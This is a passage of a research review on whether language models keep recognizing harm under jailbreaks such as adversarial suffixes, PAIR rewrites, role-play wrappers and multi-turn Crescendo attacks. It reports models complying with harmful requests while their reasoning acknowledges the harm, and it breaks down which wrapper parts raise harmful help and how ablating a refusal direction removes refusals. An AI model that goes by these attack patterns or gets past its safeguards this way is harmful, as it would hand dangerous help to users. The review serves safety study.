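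During the PAIR attack, the refusal direction was active just before the answer began, but the model complied anyway, so a high reading on that direction evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. This fits poorly with the researchers' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model is reading the prompt. The mismatch may have to do with how they built the direction, by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts at the answer-start position. A direction built this way separates refused from accepted prompts only as long as the model refuses the harmful ones.

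PAIR's negative harmfulness reading may also reflect something other than harm. It appeared across nearly all of Llama's layers and was strongest in the first few and the last few. Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded questions, so the model represents them as even less harmful than ordinary benign prompts. That could explain the negative readings in the late layers. In the earliest layers, however, a token's hidden state still mostly reflects the token itself, and the model has done little to work out what the message means. The direction was derived from short, blunt harmful commands from AdvBench and harmless general conversations from UltraChat, so it may partly separate writing styles, including how messages end. The negative readings in the middle layers are better evidence that rewriting weakens harm recognition.

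The evidence from Qwen is less clear because the paper's descriptions of it conflict. According to one passage, PAIR prompts have moderate to high values on both directions, but according to another, PAIR drives the harmfulness reading negative in both models. CodeAttack's prompts, by contrast, overlap with benign ones in both models.

For CodeAttack, a reading near zero could mean that the model missed the harm or that the direction doesn't apply to this kind of text. Neither set of examples used to compute the directions contained prompts disguised as code, and Chua and colleagues report that the hidden states of CodeAttack prompts are almost perpendicular to both directions. They propose adding such attacks to the examples. Matched benign requests in the same code format would also help.

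Together, these two studies suggest that recognition depends largely on whether the attack preserves the request's wording. DAN, suffixes and most templates leave the wording intact, and the harmfulness signal usually remains. Persuasion and PAIR replace the wording and CodeAttack breaks it up, and the signal often weakens or disappears. Qwen2's 53.5% on templates is an exception.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives another reason to expect exceptions. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many separate features, to distinguish harm features from refusal features. Harmful requests paraphrased to look harmless succeeded 70% of the time against each of the two models tested, but the harm features behaved differently in the two models.

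### Why studies of suffixes seem to disagree

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report the best-known result on suffixes in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction that controls refusal. Removing it from the hidden states made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They computed a candidate direction at every layer for every template token after the message, and kept the one that affected refusal most while changing little else.

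"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also studied one adversarial suffix in a small model, Qwen 1.8B. The experiment used 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. Each was run alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the refusal direction was strongly active for the plain requests and stayed so with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless requests. The random suffixes show that adding gibberish is not enough to produce the drop.

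This is compatible with the finding that suffixes leave harmfulness scores high. Arditi and colleagues measured hidden states at the answer-start position, where they group by refusal. They contrast their result with a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and others, which found that suffixes had little effect on the representation of harmfulness. They also warn that the "refusal direction" is named for what it does and might represent "harm" or "danger". If it did, their result would mean that the suffix hid the harm. The mismatched prompts in Zhao and colleagues' experiment count against this interpretation, but they were tested on different models.

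A sharper conflict comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), which concluded that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harmfulness. Starting from 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, they studied the types that worked best on four models: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They built a harmfulness direction by asking ChatGPT to rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, which controls for style and topic much better than comparing two unrelated datasets. Successful jailbreaks had clearly lower readings on this direction than plain requests. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

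Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness readings at the tag that marks the end of the instruction, which is a template token. If hidden states there mostly reflect refusal, these are largely refusal readings, and we would expect them to fall when a jailbreak succeeds. As one check, they added their harmfulness direction to harmless questions and the model refused, but adding a refusal direction would have the same effect.

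Aware of this problem, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over every token of the prompt. The reductions were similar, though weaker in every model except MPT. This suggests that the token used to build the direction doesn't fully explain the reductions. However, they appear to have still read the direction at the end-of-instruction tag, so the repeated analysis doesn't show what happens at the end of the message.

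The layout of the prompts may explain some of these results. The two types of jailbreak that lowered the reading most were among those that place the harmful request in a list of harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a recipe, with at least one harmless task after it. Most of such a message is harmless, so a lower reading at its end doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to recognize the harmful part.

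The size of the drop in perceived harmfulness also did not match how often an attack succeeded. The poem attack, one of the two with the largest drops, succeeded on only 32.67% of requests in Vicuna 13B. An "evil confidant" persona succeeded on 96.88% in Qwen1.5, where the drop seemed less pronounced. Ball and colleagues infer that lowering perceived harmfulness may be one of several ways jailbreaks succeed, but they caution that their evidence is correlational.

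Studies of suffixes probably disagree mostly because they take their readings at different tokens. Zhao and colleagues obtained both results from the same kind of attack, with low refusal scores at the start of the answer and high harmfulness scores at the end of the message. The choice of token may also explain the disagreement about personas, but the models differ there too, and these studies don't report both positions for the models that Ball and colleagues used. It can't explain the results for rewriting, because persuasion and PAIR lower the harmfulness reading even at the end of the message.

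Researchers have not settled on a standard token position for reading harm recognition. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads it at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. In the standard Llama 3 template, that fifth token is the marker that closes the user's message. Comparing the two readings therefore compares different stages of processing as well as different models.

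### What the order of tokens rules out

Later text can't change a token's hidden state, so a probe on the request's own tokens gives the same harm reading however strong the attack suffix is. An unchanged reading is therefore not evidence that recognition survived the attack.

The same limit applies to harmless requests. If someone asks how to kill a guard and then adds that the question is about a video game, the hidden state at "guard" can't reflect that fact. Any judgment that takes the whole message into account has to appear at the end of the message or later.

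Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, which mostly avoids this problem. When an attacker appends a suffix, that position should be the last token of the suffix. A high harmfulness score there is much more informative than a high score at the request, because it means that the signal has reached a token that comes after the attack. However, the score is then read from a fragment of gibberish, while the cluster centers come from the final words of ordinary requests. Scoring harmless requests with the same suffix would show how much this mismatch affects the result.

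When a jailbreak wraps the request in other text, the readings depend on where the request sits. One persona template that Zhao and colleagues reproduce puts the request last, so the persona can affect the request's hidden states, and the request and the message end at the same point. Other jailbreaks put instructions after the request. One type that Ball and colleagues tested lists rules against apologizing or adding warnings, states the request, then repeats the rules. The request's hidden states can reflect the first set of rules but not the repetition. If the harm signal is strong at the request and weak at the start of the answer, the closing rules may be responsible, and only readings from the tokens in between could show where the signal fades.

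Ball and colleagues plotted their harmfulness reading at each token of a harmful question with no attack, and found that it started very low and rose steeply toward the end. Comparing a plain request with an attacked one therefore requires taking the reading at the same token of the request in both. Otherwise, the difference may reflect token position instead of the attack's effect.

Later text can't erase the harm signal at the request, but it can affect how much of that signal reaches the answer. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew mainly on the request, but with the adversarial suffix in place, they shifted toward the suffix and contributed much less to the refusal direction. The harm information at the request was still available, but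 these heads took in less of it. This is consistent with a broken link between recognition and refusal, although the evidence comes from one suffix in one small model.

Experiments that strengthen the harm signal give mixed results. Zou and others found that amplifying the representation of harmfulness increased refusal even under jailbreaks, which suggests that a strong enough harm signal could still trigger refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, fixing the harm features at a chosen level had less effect as the suppression caused by a suffix increased. This suggests that the link between harm recognition and refusal weakens gradually, so a suffix may leave the model's recognition of a harmful request intact while reducing its influence on the answer.

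## Does harm recognition survive role-play?

If a role-play wrapper made a model miss the harm in a request, the hidden states of the request's tokens might differ less between harmful and benign requests. Chowdhury and colleagues found little sign of this. The difference faded mainly where the answer begins, a pattern they call safety-relay attenuation.

### How the study measured the difference

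The study covers 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another public collection, each matched with a benign request. The model received every request without a wrapper and in four wrappers, which cast it as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, an operator in a simulated attack exercise or a historian of security breaches. Each wrapper begins with the persona, followed by a scenario containing the request and then a task with rules for the answer.

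These wrappers almost eliminated refusal. The four models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without them, depending on the model and the collection, but average refusal fell to between 0% and 10.4% with them.

The researchers took the requests that a model refused without a wrapper and sorted them into two groups. In the reversed group the wrapper ended the refusal, and in the retained group the model still refused. For each group and layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for benign requests from the average for harmful ones. Call this difference *r* without the wrapper and *δ* inside it. The score is the part of *δ* that lies along *r*, as a fraction of *r*:

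$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong along its original direction as before, and 0 means that nothing is left along that direction. The researchers call the score harmfulness retention when they compute it over the request's tokens, and refusal transfer when they compute it over the template tokens that open the answer. These are the AdvBench averages for the last quarter of each model's layers:

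| Model | Retention, reversed | Retention, retained | Transfer, reversed | Transfer, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | no cases | 0.07 | no cases |

Retention was about the same whether or not the attack worked, and in Gemma it was slightly higher when it did. Transfer was two to three times as high when the model still refused as when the attack worked. The pattern was the same on HarmBench.

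A low score can mean that the difference shrank, changed direction, or both. In Llama's reversed group on AdvBench, the difference at the request kept 99% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the original. At the start of the answer, it kept 29% of its length and had a similarity of 0.47. Chowdhury and colleagues caution that lost length does not measure lost information, since a small difference may still be enough to tell harmful from benign.

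The pattern also appeared outside the main experiment. In Llama-3.1-70B, the attack-exercise wrapper raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. For requests that the model refused without the wrapper but gave harmful help with under it, retention was 0.74 and transfer was 0.07. In a smaller test with automatically generated role-play prompts, retention was 0.88 to 0.94 in three models and transfer was below 0.09.

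### Whether retention amounts to recognition

Apart from the tiny constant, the score for a group of requests is the average of its pairs' scores. A retention of 0.80 could mean that every pair kept 80% of the difference, or that four fifths of the pairs kept all of it and the rest kept none. The scores therefore can't establish that a model recognized any particular request as harmful, which is what J(x, a) is about.

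Retention could also stay high even if the model made no judgment of harm, because a harmful request and its benign match must differ in some words, and the wrapper doesn't change those words. The matching removes differences of topic and form, but the score may still partly track vocabulary typical of harmful requests. The closing task and rules can't affect retention, because they come after the request.

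Low transfer in the reversed group partly reflects the fact that the model stopped refusing. Without a wrapper, the model refuses every harmful request in this group and answers most of the benign ones. Inside the wrapper, it answers nearly all of both. Hidden states at the start of the answer cluster mainly by whether the model refuses, so the difference in those states between harmful and benign requests should shrink inside the wrapper even if the model's judgment of harm is unchanged.

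The wrapper may also narrow the difference between harmful and benign requests by making the benign ones look more harmful. In one version of the attack-exercise wrapper, the automated judge labeled 31.4% of Llama's answers to benign requests as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell whether these answers contained harmful material, discussed attacks for defensive purposes or were mislabeled. If the scenario makes every request resemble part of an attack, the difference could shrink without harmful requests seeming any safer.

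The inconsistent use of a system message, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, matters less. For every model except Gemma, the prompts without a wrapper included one and the wrapped prompts did not. Its absence could have lowered refusal or altered the hidden states. But Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its scores resemble the other models'. Refusal also fell from 78.0% to 4.4% in a separate experiment that kept the system message policy fixed.

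The other weakness is that some retained groups were tiny. The threat-analyst wrapper had only four retained AdvBench requests in Llama and none in Gemma or Qwen2.5. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using a common reference direction and only the wrappers with at least 20 retained requests. Transfer was still 0.22 to 0.45 higher in the retained group.

### Which parts of the wrapper matter

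To find out how the wrappers work, the researchers divided each into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. (They call the closing instructions a suffix, but these are ordinary sentences.) The results are averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

| Text around the harmful request | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
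| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

No single part does much alone. The scenario adds 5.4 percentage points to harmful help and the closing instructions add 12.5, so if their effects simply added up, the two together would produce a rate of 31.8%. The actual rate is 65.8%. This excess is the interaction between them:

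$$I = [H(SU) - H(U)] - [H(S) - H(0)]$$

*H* is the rate of harmful help, *S* is the scenario, *U* is the closing instructions and 0 is the request alone. When the persona is already present, the positive interaction disappears, and the scenario and closing instructions together add slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. With Qwen3 included, the interaction is 35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 points with it.

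The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain. In the worst case, relabeling those and the answers it called neither refusals nor harmful could reverse the sign of either of these interactions. The same relabeling would shrink the large effect of adding closing instructions to a scenario, but the effect would remain positive.

The effect of the closing instructions is better evidence about recognition than the interactions are. Adding these instructions to the scenario raised harmful help from 19.3% to 65.8%, although the hidden states at the request were identical in both prompts, so this part of the attack can't work by erasing a harm signal at the request. It could still change the model's judgment of the whole message, if a request for a report with countermeasures seems less harmful than a request for instructions.

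A small test on Llama suggests that a scenario's instruction affects whether the model gives harmful help. Llama refused every sampled request when the instruction was to explain how to carry out an activity, but gave harmful help with 53.1% to 81.2% of requests when it was to analyze the activity, depending on the wording. Llama may have recognized the same harm in both cases and tolerated it when asked for analysis, or it may have judged analysis to be less harmful.

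### Restoring and removing refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the hidden states at the start of the answer to test whether the weakened difference affects behavior. In a repair, they ran a harmful request in its wrapper and added back the missing difference, *r* − *δ*, at one layer. In an ablation, they ran the request without a wrapper and removed the hidden state's component along *r*.

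At the best layer and strength for each wrapper, repair brought refusal to 71% to 100% in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Ablation eliminated 56% to 97% of refusals, but these best results came from strengths that reversed the component instead of just removing it. The researchers used the same requests to build the directions and to measure the effects, so the figures are probably optimistic. Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, repair raised refusal by 99.2 points with the attack-exercise wrapper but by only 0.2 with the military one.

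The edits show that hidden states at this position can control refusal, but not that the repair restored a judgment of harm, because *r* also separates refused from answered requests there. An edit that restored only the influence of harm recognition should not change how the model responds to benign requests.

The researchers checked this in a further experiment, which they call steering. They shifted the answer-start states of prompts containing a scenario and closing instructions toward the average for prompts without the scenario. They used the same shift for harmful and benign requests and tested it on 258 pairs, although 230 of those had appeared in earlier analyses. Refusal changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

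| Model | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +13.9 | +0.3 |

Gemma ended up refusing 88.6% of the benign requests, so steering did little more than make it refuse. Llama's results differed greatly between two neighboring layers, which its average doesn't show. At layer 13, refusal of benign requests rose by about 66 points. At layer 12, it rose by only about 1 point, while refusal of harmful requests rose by about 31.

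The layer 12 result is some of the study's best evidence that harm recognition survives. The same shift made Llama refuse many harmful requests but almost no benign ones, so the model must still have been able to tell them apart at that stage. The result also suggests that a stronger push can still turn this recognition into refusal, which fits the idea that the model recognized the harm but something else outweighed that recognition.

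A finer edit in Llama was also selective. The researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those the same heads produced for the same request without the scenario. Refusal of harmful requests rose by 62.8 points and refusal of benign ones by 0.4. The small rise in benign refusals offers limited reassurance, because only 14.3% of the benign answers were useful even before the edit. The researchers also did not establish what the heads do. The heads seemed to respond to whether the scenario asked for action or analysis, but swapping their outputs between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed behavior.

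### Reasoning that acknowledges the risk

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) searched this reasoning for statements that a request was harmful. They used 80 fictional characters, 20 at each of four moral levels from heroes to villains, and matched each with five harmful tasks. A language model rewrote each task as a scene suited to the character, keeping the task's harmful goal.

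The character a model played strongly affected whether it complied. Qwen3-32B complied with 57.9% of the tasks when it had no role. In the rewritten scenes, it complied with 16.0% as a hero and 86.0% as a villain. Without a role, it complied with 60.0% of the heroes' tasks and 60.0% of the villains', so the gap did not come from heroes receiving easier tasks. Of the eight models tested, GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, complying with only 4.0% of the villains' tasks.

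Four of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the models had identified the request as harmful, illegal or against safety policy in their reasoning. They also used it to look for excuses described in moral disengagement, psychologist Albert Bandura's theory about how people do harm without feeling they have done wrong. The main one was moral justification, which here meant arguing that the model had to comply to stay true to its character.

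Qin and colleagues published these rates separately, so the rates give only bounds on how often a model both acknowledged the risk and complied, as with the averages for judging and answering. The last column gives the bounds for the villain scenes.

| Model | Acknowledged the risk | Justified complying by the role | Complied | Acknowledged and complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 83.8% | 47–64% |
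| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 52–66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 93.9% | 73.5% | 28–54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 17.2% | 4.0% | 0–4% |

In at least about half of the villain scenes, then, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B wrote that the request was harmful or forbidden and fulfilled it anyway. This is more direct evidence than a judgment made in a fresh conversation, because the models wrote the acknowledgment during the attack.

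The paper gives a higher headline figure, claiming that in 92% of successful villain attacks, the reasoning identified the harm and then justified complying. That doesn't fit the results for Qwen3-32B, which had a justification rate of 92.0%. It complied in 86 of 100 villain scenes, but its reasoning acknowledged the risk in only 66 of the 100, so at most 66 of the 86 successes (77%) can match the description. The 92% appears to count every justification, including those in reasoning that never mentioned a risk.

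The study does not show whether role-play reduced recognition of harm, because it reports acknowledgment rates for villain scenes but none for the same tasks without a role. It also has no matched benign requests to test whether a model playing a villain calls harmless favors illegal too. The researchers compared the judge with human annotators on compliance, fidelity to the role and the excuses, but they give no agreement figure for acknowledging the risk.

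Qin and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was related to the final answer. A second judge saw only the reasoning and predicted whether the model would comply, and its predictions matched the final answer 93.5% of the time. But the judge could predict this accurately from reasoning that ends with a decision to comply, even if the earlier remark about harm had no influence on that decision. The researchers describe the written reasoning as a proxy for the model's decision process, not a direct measurement of its hidden states.

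The MD-Shield defense trains a model to reject the argument that it should comply to stay in character. GPT-4 rewrote failures into 180 examples, each with reasoning that identifies the urge to comply for consistency, checks for real-world harm and rejects the excuse, followed by a refusal in the character's voice. Training Qwen3-8B on these examples, along with some harmless role-play, cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 8.6% on held-out cases and from 40.7% to 6.0% on a separate set of persuasion attacks.

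This improvement doesn't confirm that the excuse caused the failures, because the examples also teach the model to look for real harm and may strengthen recognition itself. RealSafe-R1, a model trained on general safety reasoning, did better on both tests, with attack success rates of 5.0% and 0%. MD-Shield had a clearer advantage in staying in character, scoring 0.91 for role fidelity on a third set of role-play attacks, compared with 0.70 for RealSafe-R1.

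### Verdicts given in character

MD-Shield's refusals are meant to express the character's own standards, such as a thief's professional pride. These refusals may be safe, but they don't show whether the model refused because of the harm or because the character would have. Reasoning that acknowledges a risk is ambiguous in the same way. If a villain calls a plan illegal in an inner monologue and then goes ahead with it, the remark may express the model's own assessment or just be part of a convincing portrayal.

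The wording of an acknowledgment provides some evidence of whether it comes from the model or the character it is playing. A fictional villain is unlikely to remark that a request violates safety policy, but could plausibly say that it is illegal. Qin and colleagues count both remarks as acknowledging the risk, so their rates may include both the model's judgments and the character's. GPT-OSS-20B mostly failed to stay in character, so its acknowledgments are more likely to be its own, but it also rarely complied.

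A character may also deny harm that the model has recognized internally. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied a similar difference between what models say and what they represent internally as true. For example, a model playing Aristotle may deny that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the study used probes to test whether its internal representation of truth changed too. When a prompt assigned the character, the model's statements changed but the representation changed little. Some kinds of training produced larger shifts, especially training that caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves broadly.

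Jailbreak personas normally come from a prompt, so this result suggests that what a character says about harm is a poor guide to what the model represents. The result is only suggestive because harm, unlike astronomical facts, depends on context. A threat in a play is less harmful than the same words in a letter, so a model's judgment of harm could reasonably change inside a story while its representation of the facts stays the same.

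A researcher could test this by giving a model the same request while it plays a hero and while it plays a villain, then comparing its stated verdicts with its harmfulness readings at the same token. If the verdict changed with the character but the reading did not, the verdict would probably be part of the role-play.

Asking the model to drop the role and answer as itself removes part of the attack, so its verdict may differ from the one it would have reached inside the role. If the model stays in the role, the verdict may reflect the character's judgment rather than its own.

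## Does harm recognition survive a long conversation?

A role-play wrapper usually contains the whole harmful request in one message. In a gradual attack, the last message can be a few words that refer to something the model wrote earlier, so the model has to use the previous turns to recognize the harm. But those turns may also make the request seem harmless.

### How the reading changes as turns accumulate

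Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the model the same harmful answer after different contexts. They also used probes to measure how the model's harm reading depended on the number of turns in a Crescendo attack.

They collected 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each a single request with its answer. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to classify each answer token as coming from the harmful or harmless set, based on the model's hidden state at that token. They used the probe to measure the harmful share of a jailbroken answer, which is the percentage of its tokens that the probe assigns to the harmful set.

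To test the effect of conversation length, the researchers gave the model only the last *k* exchanges of each attack, so *k* = 1 meant just the final question and answer. The harmful share tended to fall as *k* grew, both in the original Llama-3-8B and the version hardened with circuit breakers. Most of the drop usually came between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which may have differed too much from the harmful training examples.

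They also compared the full attack with three altered versions:

| What comes before the final answer | What differs from the attack | Harmful share of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history as one user message | Nothing marks the earlier replies as the model's own | Nearly the same |
| The history with the model's earlier replies masked | Only the user's messages can influence the answer | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
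| A direct request for the harmful goal | The history is gone and the goal is explicit | Much higher |

Putting the history in one message tests whether it matters that the model appears to have written the earlier replies. This barely changed the readings, so the content of the replies seems to matter more than who appears to have written them. Masking the replies tests the effect of their content. In a conversation about making an illegal drug, masking them raised the harmful share, so they had been making the final answer look more harmless. Where masking had little effect, the user's messages probably influenced the readings more than the replies did.

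The direct request produced the most consistent increase, but it both removes the history and states the goal bluntly. Comparing the full conversation with the last exchange alone is better evidence about the effect of the history, since neither version contains the blunt request.

Because the researchers supplied the harmful answer, these readings come after the point at which the model would have decided whether to answer. They can't show whether it recognized the harm before then. When the hardened model responded to the single-message versions itself, it complied in four cases and refused in the firearms case.

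The probes were at least 99.7% accurate on held-out tokens, but this figure probably overstates how well they generalize. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, so tokens from one answer could be in both the training and test sets. The hardened model had also been fine-tuned to separate the same two sets of exchanges, which makes the probes' task easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some other difference between single exchanges and Crescendo conversations. Placing the same harmful answers after long, unrelated conversations would show whether any long history lowers the probes' reading.

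### A lower reading can still separate harmful from harmless

Husieva and Alvarez took their harm readings at the end of the user's message. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under three gradual attacks. Besides Crescendo, they used ActorAttack, which approaches its goal through a network of fictional actors linked to that goal, and X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and carry out the conversation.

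They computed one harmfulness direction from goals presented alone, another from the same goals after harmless filler turns, and a third from the last messages of complete conversations. They then used AUROC to measure how well each direction separated harmful from harmless conversations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

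Separation improved over successive turns, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The direction computed from complete conversations worked best, while the other two were less reliable, particularly in earlier layers. Removing the history or compressing it into one message usually made separation worse.

These results are compatible with the falling harmful share, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the harmful share is the fraction of texts that score above a fixed boundary. Suppose harmful texts score 3 and harmless ones −3, with the boundary at 0. If a long conversation lowers every score by 4, the harmful texts score −1 and the harmless ones −7. The probe then labels every text harmless, although the two groups are as far apart as before.

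Sturgeon and colleagues found this kind of shift in their truth probes. Adding a chat template raised or lowered the scores, but true statements still mostly scored above false ones (AUROC 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen3 8B at the layers they used). They therefore compared differences between scores rather than the raw scores.

The two studies might disagree about gradual attacks because the scores shifted, but they also took their readings at different tokens. Better separation in later turns may not mean that the model gets better at recognizing the same harm. Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages may state the harmful aim more explicitly, which would make them easier to classify even if the long history weakened recognition.

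Their harmful and harmless test goals also differed greatly in topic. The harmful ones included requests for help with fraud and weapons, while the harmless ones included questions about Napoleon's invasion of Russia and how to roast a turkey. A direction that partly tracked topic would have done well on this test. Pairing the training goals by topic reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. Their conclusion would be more convincing if they had compared harm readings in successful and failed attacks. Their harmful group seems to include both, so strong signals in failed attacks could hide weaker ones in successful attacks.

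The harmfulness directions also varied with the attack. Those from Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most alike, while the X-Teaming direction was nearly perpendicular to both. A model may represent harm differently in each kind of conversation, or each direction may partly capture the style of the attack that produced it.

### Conversations that reverse a reading

A conversation can also reverse a reading, so that false answers score as more factual than true ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions and recorded the hidden state at the answer token for both "Yes" and "No", so they could measure how the model represented the true and false answers regardless of which it would have given.

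They trained a logistic regression, a simple kind of probe, to distinguish factual from non-factual answers, and summarized its output as a margin:

$$\mathrm{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q}\left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

*φ* is the probe's score for an answer, *a*<sup>+</sup> is the factual answer and *a*<sup>−</sup> is the non-factual one. If the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "No" scores 3 while "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe rates the false answers as more factual overall.

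In a warm-up exercise, a user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of each real answer. After two examples, the factuality margin turned negative on questions the probe had not been trained on. A direction for ethics, trained on yes-or-no questions about right and wrong, also reversed. The same thing happened in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

The researchers suspected that the original direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new factuality probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day. They wanted the probe's reading to stay the same when the model was told to reverse its answers. They then tested the probe in two conversations that were more natural. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

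The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margins for questions about each conversation's subject turned negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. These are the percentages it answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
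| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers took the scripts for these conversations from other sources and replayed Gemma's side as if Gemma had written it. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the readings reversed in much the same way. This fits the finding that Crescendo's effect hardly depended on whether earlier replies were marked as the model's own.

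Explicit fiction had a much weaker effect. The readings barely changed after the model wrote a science-fiction story, at a user's request, about a civilization inside the sun. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness did. A long text about a subject was evidently not enough to reverse the reading.

The readings reversed somewhat less strongly in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion-parameter one, and changed little in the 4-billion-parameter one. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest one may follow long contexts poorly.

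The main experiments all concern factuality. Lampinen and colleagues tested ethics only in the "opposite day" conversation, where the user had told the model to reverse its answers, and they did not test harmfulness in either natural conversation. The results show that a long conversation can reverse a reading, but not how often harm readings reverse during an attack.

### Has the judgment changed, or the direction?

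Suppose a probe rates a request as harmful in a fresh conversation and as harmless after twenty turns. The model may have changed its judgment, so that J(x, a) is now 0. Or the direction may no longer stand for harm in this conversation, in which case the model may still judge the request harmful and the probe is simply wrong. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | If the judgment changed | If the direction's meaning changed |
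|---|---|---|
| Score items unrelated to the conversation | The probe still classifies them correctly | The probe may get them wrong too |
| Fit a new direction inside the conversation, using unrelated items | The disputed item still scores as harmless | The disputed item scores as harmful again |
| Add the old direction to the hidden states | The effect on answers stays the same | The effect weakens or reverses |
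| Ask questions that depend on the disputed judgment | The answers follow the new judgment | The answers follow the old one |

On opposite day, a change in the direction's meaning is the better explanation. The readings reversed on questions unrelated to the examples in the prompt. Gemma also answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must still have had information about which answers were right. The probe was probably tracking the answer the instructions called for.

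The natural conversations are harder to explain. The reversal affected only the subject under discussion, which suggests that the model changed its judgment of particular claims. But the direction could also represent what the current speaker would say, which would match the truth for most science questions but not for questions about chakras. Training the probe on opposite-day examples prevents it from following an instruction to reverse every answer, but not from following a role.

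Another experiment supports the role explanation. Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the readings switched as the model alternated between the two sides. The researchers attribute this to role-play rather than a deeper change in the model's knowledge or "beliefs".

They also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the user asked for a review and the model criticized its earlier replies. The margin for questions about chakras moved back toward the correct answers but remained negative. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions got worse, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that criticizing itself may have made the model less confident. The margin changed without a matching change in the answers, so it does not reliably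 measure what the model will treat as true.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering with a different direction, read just before the answer, that predicted whether the model would say "Yes" or "No". Without a conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras, but its effect on questions about consciousness stayed similar. A direction's influence on behavior can therefore reverse, but this doesn't show whether the factuality direction's meaning changed, because the two directions come from different tokens.

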